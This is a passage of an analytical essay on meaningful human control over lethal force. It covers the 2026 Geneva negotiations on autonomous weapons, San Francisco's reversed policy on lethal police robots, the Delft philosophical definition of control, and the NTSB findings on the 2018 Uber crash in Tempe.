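The United States was less demanding about what happens after launch. It proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible". It objected to the words "in a timely manner" in the paragraph on deactivation, because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on a weapon's operation. It also objected on legal and practical grounds to the ban on weapons that change their own mission parameters. In the example of the munition and the clinic, the American text would require the commander to assess the attack before launch, but not to cancel it if she had no feasible way to do so.

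China's delegate wanted human control to be the core of the paragraph, arguing that judgement is embedded in people's control over weapons, and asked for the older word order. The delegate then proposed removing most of the details that would have made this control specific. China was concerned about limits on scale, duration and geographical scope because, it said, battles differ and no list can be complete. It wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets. It also thought the paragraph on mission parameters might amount to constant human control. Under its proposal, deactivation mechanisms would be included in the design "as needed".

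Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. At the preparatory meeting later in September, its delegate claimed that autonomous weapons have big humanitarian advantages, according to the United Nations transcript. In March, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint had listed Russia and the United States among the opponents of any new legally binding instrument, who argue that existing law is enough.

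The terms a government prefers are a poor guide to what it will accept. China and Russia were comfortable with "human control" but resisted restrictions on how they exercise it. The United States avoided the phrase but offered three duties that it considered already binding. China was no closer than the United States to the campaigners on limits of time and place, which the campaigners cared most about, even though its vocabulary was closer to theirs.

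### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. In a machine-made transcript from the United Nations (2026), he says he removed the former paragraph 34. Austria's delegate said this paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other issues, which matches a passage in the December text against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" might weaken existing obligations, so the chair left the subject to future negotiations.

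Switzerland's delegate called what remained "the minimum" for moving forward and warned that any more deletions could put the whole package at risk. Brazil considered further dilution untenable. The Republic of Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood.

More deletions came anyway, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The last four terms were probably cut in the final day and a half, since on Thursday the chair was still defending a paragraph with terms that some delegations did not recognise as part of humanitarian law, and had just added a clarification to save it.

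The text's scope may have narrowed less than Human Rights Watch reports. The group writes that it went from all international law to humanitarian law alone. A week later, the chair told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement serve compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a formula the United States had proposed. Norway had said it could accept this wording because it would cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

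On Friday evening, when the text was almost complete, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood several points, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. It said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. It also said that the word "must" in the text reflects obligations that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the detailed rules on attacks. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

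The statement records one government's view and cannot change what the others agreed to. Others had made similar claims about legal standards, though. Australia and Israel had both said that control and judgement are means of complying with the law, not a separate obligation. The Red Cross had also said that control over effects was no new rule, but it meant that the law *already* requires people to anticipate and limit what their weapons do, so a state without such control is breaking it now. Türkiye used nearly the same proposition to make sure that the paragraph would add nothing to its duties. Agreement that the words create no new standard therefore leaves open the more important question of how much the existing standard requires.

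The chair then suspended the meeting and recommended to the delegations that "we stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a conference run past its deadline while formally remaining on the same day. This is presumably why he dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

The adopted report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The paragraph numbers of the passage on human judgement and control changed during the week. In the July draft, the passage and its attached measures were in paragraph 36. The chair split them into paragraphs 36 to 38 at the start of the session, and by Thursday these had become paragraphs 35 to 37. Judging from Türkiye's references on Friday, the measures appear to have ended up in paragraph 36, with the one on mission parameters at 36(d), and the characterisation of the weapons remained in paragraph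 25.

### Whether "meaningful" survived

The talks dropped the word "meaningful". By September, a side event at the session advertised a talk on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The word now appears mainly outside the agreed text. For instance, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot "meaningfully" control.

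This was arguably a real loss, because Article 36 had put "meaningful" in front of "human control" to stop governments from relying on a weak sense of control. Without "meaningful" and "human", "control" can again refer to parameters that someone set months ago, or to a cut-off in the software. Bangladesh and Nigeria asked the chair to make clear that indirect control must not become nominal or merely procedural. Sri Lanka's delegate went further and called the word "indirect" "a critical legal loophole", because it might reduce control to programming before the mission.

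The deletions suggest the same conclusion. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had described testing and adequate predictability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". It had also asked for two additions to the July draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. The other would have limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be full of commuters by the time the weapon strikes.

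On the other side, the adjective was never what told a commander how to behave. Article 36 itself admitted in 2013 that a definition was still to come, and the rolling text supplied a good deal of one. Most of the elements that Article 36, and later Roff and Moyes, asked for have a counterpart in the drafts:

| Element of meaningful control | Counterpart in the 2025–26 drafts | What is known of it in September 2026 |
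|---|---|---|
| Users understand the effects in that place | People can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | The chair described the final report as requiring that people can understand the anticipated effects |
| Each attack stays small | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The chair's text early that week omitted the number of engagements; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back |
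| A person makes a fresh judgement when the task changes | No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Kept; Türkiye reads it as allowing functions that a person authorised beforehand |
| Someone can intervene in time | Timely deactivation or neutralisation | In the chair's text early that week; the US objected to "timely" |
| Predictable and transparent technology | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Deleted, according to Human Rights Watch |
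| Particular people answer for the outcome | Responsible chain of command, investigation of incidents | The chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements |

The number of engagements may be the most important item in the table, although it looks like the most technical. Article 36 feared that a whole day of strikes could be assessed as one attack, and a cap on engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon would directly prevent that. Norway's delegate called the cap "a very practical way" to keep the results in line with what people had judged before activation. The general term "scale of operation" is much easier to stretch than a cap, though those who wanted to leave the number out could argue that the term already covers it.

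The sentence that introduces the list of measures determines whether the list has any force. Canada said the measures are neither obligatory nor cumulative, and Israel wanted the introduction to read "can include, where appropriate". Pakistan feared "a menu" from which states would pick what suited them. Its delegate said that if states could not make the measures mandatory, they should at least not make them optional. The chair's solution early that week was a sentence that made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway thought "quite clever". Ukraine had said that leaving terms undefined can be a deliberate strategy, provided that states choose it "with our eyes open".

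On balance, the substance survives as a set of recognised practices, but without the claim that all of them are compulsory. A commander who followed the whole December list would exercise something very close to what Article 36 demanded. But a state that picked items from the list could drop the time limit and the means of recall and still say that it had respected the agreed text. Reversing the nouns makes this a little easier to say, and the introductory sentence makes it much easier.

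### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by the campaign groups Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. By the September session, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

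Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put the idea to the conference, but it failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st with an agreement to spend two more years, until 2028, on an instrument.

The delegates again argued over which verb to use. The conference president told reporters that some objected to "negotiate", and Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that they settled on "develop". Other reports have "elaborate", probably because of translation. Either verb allows work on a text to begin without committing anyone to a treaty. The expert group is to draw up the instrument and recommend its legal nature, and Anews' *UN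 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a binding protocol is one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

Accounts differ slightly on who prevented one. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. RTS named both the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times also blamed both countries, but blamed mostly Russia for the obstruction that week.

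The September wording would matter more in a binding protocol than in a political declaration. In a declaration, "control and human judgement" would mostly describe good practice. States would have to give the words some legal effect in a protocol, and they would argue again, with much more at stake, over whether a commander must be able to recall a munition.

The same governments behave differently in the UN General Assembly, where none of them has a veto. In 2024, for example, the Assembly adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another, and the ICRC read it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That is more than twice the number of states that had declared support for negotiations on binding rules, so some states clearly vote for such resolutions without wanting a treaty.

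The Assembly could also host negotiations, or willing states could hold their own. After the 2021 failure, UNA-UK compared the situation to the one that had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

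## Police robots that can use lethal force

In July 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman by detonating an explosive carried to him by a remotely operated robot. People steered the robot, knew whom it was approaching and decided when to set off the explosive. Because the robot did not select its target, it was not an autonomous weapon under the definition that delegates use in Geneva. The attack also seems to pass the test that Article 36 had set three years earlier, because the police had information about the target, one of them began the attack by a positive act, and identifiable officers could answer for the result.

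The killing still caused alarm, so a lack of human control cannot be the only thing that troubles people about killing by machine. It is hard to tell from Dallas alone what else concerned them, because the public debate began only after the police had acted. Six years later, San Francisco debated the issue before anyone there had used a robot in this way, and the debate left a record of drafts, amendments and votes.

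### San Francisco's two votes

The question became public because of a state law, California's Assembly Bill 481, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2021. According to an ordinance passed by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, the law requires police forces to get their governing body's approval to fund, acquire and use certain equipment. Mission Local (2022) explained that each force must also report every year which military-style weapons it holds, what they cost, how officers may use them and how officers used them in the previous year.

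The San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) therefore had to write down what its robots were for. It had 17, of which 12 worked. Officers used them to examine suspected bombs or to see in places with poor visibility, and had never used one to deliver an explosive, according to KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Letting SFPD Deploy Robots That Use Lethal Force*. The draft policy, which California Globe reproduced, nevertheless makes robots "a deadly force option". It allows this only when officers or other people are in imminent danger of death and this risk "outweighs any other force option" that the department has.

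The last condition makes little sense as written because it weighs a risk against a type of force. It was presumably meant to require that nothing else would remove the danger, but an officer could also have read it as permission to use the robot whenever it seemed the best tool. The department told Mission Local that it had no specific plan for how a robot would apply lethal force, because the need would be rare and exceptional.

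On 29 November 2022 the supervisors discussed the policy for more than two hours and approved it by 8 votes to 3, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). KQED reports that they had first tightened it by requiring officers to try alternative force or de-escalation and conclude that these could not subdue the suspect, and by allowing only a limited number of high-ranking officers to authorise a lethal use. The amended text, which Government Fleet quotes from CNN, refers to "alternative force options or de-escalation tactics". Read literally, the "or" meant that officers who had already tried other force, such as shooting, would not have had to try de-escalation.

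The robots would carry explosives, not guns. Symon (2022), in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations*, noted that police had used robots against suspects in extreme situations before. Police chief William Scott called the robots "a last resort option" in a statement from the San Francisco Police Department (2022). He argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his officers needed a way to save lives if it came to the city. Mayor London Breed also defended the policy.

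A week later, on 6 December, the board reversed its decision, changing the clause into a prohibition and sending the question of lethal robots back to a committee. Law Officer's *San Francisco officials reverse course and ban lethal robots* (2022) says the vote was unanimous, but Law Officer is a strongly pro-police site and was relaying a Washington Examiner report. The article attributes the reversal to anger from police oversight groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the public defender's office.

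The ordinance passed later that month. In a presentation, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) counted 11 public hearings between May and December and listed the "express prohibition" on lethal robots among the substantive changes. The department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* keeps the draft's list of occasions when robots may be used, such as bomb assessments, arrests and the execution of warrants. The sentence after that list now reads, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

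### If control was not the problem, what was?

The amended policy provided for a good deal of human control. A trained operator would have driven the robot, and a senior officer would have had to approve the killing. Whether the approval added much depends on what the senior officer could see. A police commander who agrees over the radio is in much the same position as the general at headquarters in Roff and Moyes's paper, since he knows the scene only from what the operator tells him and perhaps from the robot's camera. Requiring the commander to be present could have fixed that, but it probably would not have won over the opponents.

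Supervisor Dean Preston, who led them, gave a different reason. In the press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, he pointed to a record number of killings by police nationwide and said the city should be looking for ways to reduce police use of force, "not giving them new tools to kill people". He was objecting to more killing by police by any means, so his objection applies however skilled or attentive a robot's operator is.

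The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, objected to militarised policing more generally. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, the committee describes months of work against lethal robots "and other military weaponry". Assembly Bill 481 reflects the same concern. It covers 14 categories of equipment, including command vehicles and launchers for bean-bag rounds, so the law covers a robot because it resembles military equipment, regardless of how autonomous it is.

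Distance is a separate worry, which Christof Heyns raised before Dallas. Presenting a report to the UN General Assembly in October 2014, he asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be as readily acceptable in policing as in war. Common Dreams (2014) quotes him saying that the "decreased personal involvement of police officers in the deployment of force" raises the question of who is responsible if things go wrong. For a robot like the one in Dallas, this seems the weaker part of his case. Responsibility is not obviously harder to assign than after a rifle shot, since somebody gave the order and somebody set off the explosive.

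Operating a robot from a distance affects what both the police and the suspect can perceive. A person facing a machine may not know how to behave towards it, and may show fear that looks like a threat. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes this point about autonomous weapons, but it applies almost as well to a remotely operated robot, because the operator has to judge through a camera whether the person is trying to surrender.

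An officer in a doorway may have half a second to decide whether a man is raising a gun, and may shoot out of fear. Someone operating a robot from behind a wall is in no danger and can wait, since losing the robot would not mean losing a colleague. Robots could therefore reduce police killings if departments used them to give officers more time to decide. But the operator's safety also weakens self-defence, one of the usual justifications for killing, because a threat to a robot is not a threat to a person. The police would have to show that the suspect threatened someone other than the operator.

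The argument from precedent is about the written policy more than any single killing. Police in an emergency may do something drastic that nobody expects them to repeat, but a clause in an equipment policy makes it one of the options they train for. Supporters could answer that a department with no rule is free to improvise, and that an "only when" clause restricts it. That answer was somewhat persuasive while the choice was between a narrow permission and no rule, but much less so once the board chose a prohibition.

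### Why police need more reason to kill than soldiers do

Killings by police also fall under different law from killings in war. In an armed conflict, a soldier may attack someone for being an enemy soldier, even if that person is not firing at the time, unless he has surrendered or is out of action. The rules of distinction and proportionality mostly protect civilians. Police have no comparable group of people they may attack, and under human rights law the lawfulness of each killing depends on what the person killed was doing.

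Human Rights Watch sets out the resulting test, drawing on a UN code of conduct of 1979 and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms of 1990. Three requirements apply together:

- **Necessity.** Police may use force only when it is strictly necessary for a legitimate aim. For firearms, this means chiefly a threat to life or of serious injury.
- **Proportionality.** The force must match the seriousness of the threat.
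- **Last resort.** Police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

"Proportionality" means something different in policing than in war. In war, only harm to civilians counts against an attack, not the deaths of enemy soldiers. Police must weigh the force they use against the danger the suspect poses, so the suspect's life counts too.

Human control over an armed robot establishes who made the decision to kill, but it does not make the decision lawful. If an armed man alone in a locked room is an enemy fighter in a war, a commander may destroy the room, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. If he is a criminal suspect who has stopped shooting, has no hostage and cannot get out, the police can wait for him, and killing him would be unlawful. If he is firing at people in the street and nobody can stop him any other way, killing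 him may be lawful. A robot with an explosive could be under the same human control in all three cases.

The Dallas killing has to meet this test, and the use of a robot does not affect whether it does. That depends on whether the gunman still threatened lives when the explosive went off and whether the police had any other way left to stop him. The explosive adds a difficulty because a blast is harder than a bullet to confine to one person.

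### How policing fell outside the Geneva talks

States at the CCW have concentrated on armed conflict and left policing aside because the convention deals with the conduct of war. Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, attributes this narrow focus to the assumption that autonomous weapons are military weapons meant for armed conflict. That assumption is doubtful. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* argues that humanitarian law would never be the only legal framework for autonomous weapons, and in many cases would not be the main one.

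Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, extended the case against fully autonomous weapons from the battlefield to policing. Human Rights Watch released it on 12 May, the eve of the first UN meeting on the subject. It argued that such weapons would threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The 2025 report adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy, and gives more concrete examples. In one test it cites, an AI model of a kind that a weapon might use would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence in this error.

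Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine could not negotiate, and that police officers often end a standoff by appealing to a person's reason or emotions. This argument is stronger in policing than in war, because soldiers have no general duty to try persuasion before attacking an enemy. It is also a prediction about technology, as is the claim that software could never read people as well as an officer can. Someone who doubts these predictions could still accept the moral objection Heyns raised in 2013, which does not depend on how well the machine performs.

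The difference in law affects what a treaty would have to cover. Article 36 had demanded control over "individual attacks", a term from the law of war. Human Rights Watch now proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force". It chose those words so that the duty would also apply to police. Heyns (2017) suggested dropping "lethal" from "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for a similar reason. Police might fit an autonomous platform with less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas or rubber bullets, and a treaty confined to lethal systems could miss it.

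Acheson (2016) reports in *Out from the shadows* that Heyns and the law professor Eliav Lieblich warned the April 2016 CCW meeting of what might happen if police used an autonomous weapon programmed for war. Heyns argued that the duty to protect the public is stronger in policing than in armed conflict. Software designed to identify whom it may attack in a war would therefore be poorly suited to police work.

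### "Meaningful" enters human rights law

While CCW delegates were still discussing the phrase, Heyns applied it to policing. In February 2016, five months before Dallas, he and Maina Kiai, the UN expert on freedom of assembly, published a report on how authorities should manage demonstrations. They recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control", which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed. Heyns and Kiai also wrote that police using advanced technology must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", and that they should use remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution. The two experts thus treated remote control as a risk in itself, but did not call for a ban on it.

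The next step came from the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Heyns was by then the member responsible for drafting its general comment on peaceful assembly. The Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) shows that on 7 November Heyns told his colleagues that the paragraph on drones and autonomous weapons now included the word "meaningful" before "human intervention". He explained that the text did not bar drones, which might be tolerable when someone had taken hostages. One member said he was unsure which existing weapons counted as fully autonomous. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) reports that the experts thought such weapons were not yet available but wanted to prohibit their use at assemblies in advance.

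The final text, which the United Nations published as general comment No. 37 in 2020, holds the state fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapon it uses at an assembly. It urges great caution with such weapons because they may escalate tensions. It also says police must never use fully autonomous weapons at assemblies if the weapons can apply lethal force "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed".

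The 2019 draft covered "lethal or less-lethal force", but the final sentence mentions only lethal force. The absolute prohibition would therefore not apply to a drone that chose people in a crowd and sprayed them with tear gas. The general rules still would, and they allow tear gas only as a last resort, after a warning and a chance to leave. The committee also wrote "intervention" where Kiai and Heyns had written "control". If a drone fired by itself while an officer watched with a real chance to stop it, the officer might be capable of meaningful intervention but would not personally control the release of force.

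There is very good evidence that the weapons debate shaped this paragraph. A footnote cites the passage of the Kiai and Heyns report that recommends the ban. Heyns co-wrote that report and drafted the comment, and he had argued for meaningful human control at the CCW before the committee took up the text. He had used the adjective "meaningful" in both places for years, so coincidence is unlikely. The one gap in the evidence is that nobody mentioned Article 36 or the CCW in the discussion on 7 November.

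### The rules in force on armed police robots

California's rules did not come from the autonomous weapons talks. The San Francisco clause on robots requires trained operators and a log of each deployment, but it does not mention human control. Such a mention would be unnecessary because the clause forbids the lethal use of robots, however closely a person controls them.

| Rule | Remotely operated robot that kills | Autonomous weapon that kills | Term used |
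|---|---|---|---|
| Kiai and Heyns, 2016 (recommendation) | Only with the greatest caution | Prohibited if it requires no meaningful human control | "meaningful human control" |
| General comment No. 37, 2020 (assemblies) | Great caution; the state is fully responsible | Never, if people cannot meaningfully intervene after deployment | "meaningful human intervention" |
| San Francisco, version of 29 November 2022 | Allowed after other means fail, with senior approval | Not mentioned | None |
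| San Francisco, final policy | Forbidden | Not mentioned; the listed robots are all remotely controlled | None |

The weapons campaign left one trace in San Francisco, its slogan "killer robots", which Preston and the other opponents used. Human Rights Watch had used the phrase in 2014 as another name for *fully autonomous* weapons, but in San Francisco it meant a machine controlled by a person. Newspapers had made the phrase common long before 2022, so it is weak evidence that the opponents borrowed from the campaign. At most they borrowed the alarm associated with the phrase, and they asked for something stricter than meaningful human control. The requirement itself came from local objections to police violence and military equipment.

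Assembly Bill 481 gives people control before the police use the equipment. The supervisors decide whether the police may have a type of equipment and how they may use it, and can revisit that decision every year. This is close to what the weapons debate calls a human in command, except that the commander is an elected body instead of a military officer. The supervisors could reject lethal robots altogether, while an operator with a veto could only block a single use.

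This kind of control depends on the review behind it. 48 Hills (2024), a local news site critical of the police, reports that voters later passed a measure, promoted by Breed, that lets the police use many new technologies without the board's approval. State law still requires annual disclosure and review of military equipment, but according to Preston the review did not take place in 2023. The prohibition is also set by city policy, which a later board could vote to change.

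International rules on police use are even weaker. General comment No. 37 is an authoritative interpretation of the Covenant, but its absolute ban covers only assemblies. In an earlier comment on the right to life, the same committee took a broader but more conditional position that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless their use conforms with that right. According to Human Rights Watch, Morris Tidball-Binz, who now holds Heyns's former post, asked states in 2024 to pledge voluntarily not to use autonomous weapons at home. Such a pledge would not cover a remotely operated robot like the one in Dallas.

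## The Delft definition and its use for self-driving vehicles

Police officers steered the robot and set off the explosive in the Dallas killing, so there was little doubt about who had done it. When a machine chooses its own actions, there may be no person who is clearly responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon hits a wedding because its software mistook the line of cars for a military convoy. The commander did not pick the target and had no reason to expect the mistake, the programmers had tested the software as well as anyone could, and it makes no sense to punish the software. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where people want to hold someone responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

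Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built a general definition of meaningful human control around this problem. They took the phrase from the weapons debate, citing Article 36, Heyns, and Roff and Moyes. They argued that the principle lacked a theory, and that without one neither lawmakers nor engineers could work out which rules or design requirements followed from it. They wanted a theory that would cover cars and healthcare robots as well as weapons.

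Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that the gap can be closed simply by passing a law that makes the commander answer for whatever the weapon does. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and punishing people who lacked these would be unfair and hard to justify in court. They propose instead designing the machine and the organisation around it so that somebody actually has the control that responsibility requires.

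### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will have long asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) think responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the chain of causes. If they are right, anyone who hands a decision to a machine seems to hand it to something that can never be responsible for it. Sceptics think nobody is ever morally responsible, in which case machines create no new problem. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even though causes explain their actions, provided they have the right kind of control. The Delft definition adapts a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

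Fischer and Ravizza call the right kind of control "guidance control". It depends on the process in a person that leads to the action, and they set two requirements for that process.

- It must be moderately responsive to reasons. If the person had strong reasons to act differently, they would recognise those reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in the street who needs help, know that he should go out, and be unable to. His decision-making does not respond to a reason he accepts.
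- It must be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and they must have reached these views on the evidence. This excludes people who act on reasons that someone else planted by brainwashing or manipulation.

A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the ownership requirement because she chose the method knowing it was random, so she cannot blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory in a similar way, by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They ask whether the whole process, including both the people and the machine, meets versions of the two requirements.

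### Tracking and tracing

The Delft version of reason-responsiveness is called tracking. A system is under meaningful human control only if it demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the final effects.

"Responds" has a precise sense here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's account, you know something only if you would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was tracking the wrong property.

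A weapon has to track the facts and the reasons of the people behind it. For example, it would have to register whether there were children at the target. It would also have to change its behaviour if the facts or reasons changed in a way that matters morally.

Tracing is the version of ownership. It requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these descriptions:

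- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately praise or blame them for those effects because of their role.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver who could not control the car when he crashed is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With machines, responsibility may trace back both to an earlier moment and to another person, such as an engineer or an inspector.

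It matters that the same person meets both descriptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Everyone has acted in good faith and each group has half of the required understanding, yet there is a responsibility gap.

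Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine while it acts. Its behaviour can respond to a person's reasons because of choices made months earlier, and the person who understands the system may be far away. This put the two philosophers between two sides of an existing dispute. Peter Asaro, of the robot arms control committee, had insisted that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Roorda thought that commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that the procedures are enough, because requiring a general to understand a complicated weapon does not ensure that the general will.

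### From weapons to cars

When the paper appeared, people had used "meaningful human control" almost only in the debate about banning autonomous weapons. The paper's last section applies the definition to automated driving, where the relevant reasons are mostly public. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not a particular driver's eccentric reading of them.

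They also draw two conclusions that an engineer might not expect. The first is that control can improve without any change to the car. If its software cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, the authorities can build separate lanes to keep them apart. The second is that designers have to study the people as well as the machine. If a system leaves part of the driving to a person, somebody has to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do that part in practice, and if necessary change how they are trained and licensed.

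Other researchers built on this work. Delft University of Technology set up AiTech, an interdisciplinary research programme on meaningful human control. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper from that programme, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues report that researchers had built frameworks to analyse and quantify the factors that affect such control over automated vehicles, and that some had applied the concept to truck platooning, in which lorries drive in a closely spaced convoy. Liu and Xu describe the aim of the driving work as translating the concept into terms that engineers and policymakers can use, namely who has which task, role and responsibility over the life of the system, and what capabilities each of them needs.

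### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, less than three weeks after the Delft paper came out, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

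| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies it as a bicycle; the same two predictions | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
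| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; an emergency, so the system suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has taken over | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The relevant moral reason, to slow down for a person in the road, is very simple. The software failed to track the facts that this reason depends on. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect that a pedestrian might aim to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers often met people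 who did and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. As in the example of the wolves and the snow, the software relied on what was usual, since people usually do cross at crosswalks.

Then the software failed to track the reason itself. By 1.2 seconds before impact it had detected the coming collision, but Uber had designed it to hold back for one second without alerting the driver to the delay. After that second, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this would *prevent* the collision. If hard braking would only make the impact less severe, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gently. Any competent driver who can no longer avoid hitting someone still brakes, because a slower car is less likely to kill, but nothing in the software corresponded to that reason.

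Uber included the delay to keep false alarms from setting off violent manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a momentary suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that it reduced safety, particularly in a system that also did not brake just to soften an impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to respond when the software did not, which is legitimate under the Delft definition because it counts operators as part of the system. Neither the software nor the driver responded to the woman in time. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it.

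Tracing is harder to judge. On a lenient reading, the safety driver satisfied it. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, covering the system's limitations and including a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She knew that her job was to watch the road, and company policy forbade her to use a phone.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that people along the chain must be technically and psychologically capable of their tasks. The driver's task was to watch a system that nearly always worked and catch its rare failures. The investigators called people "very poor" at this and said that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to stop paying attention. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the system in control. Uber had also made the task harder. Until the autumn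 of 2017, each car had carried a second employee, whose job included noting unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera that faced the driver. The head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

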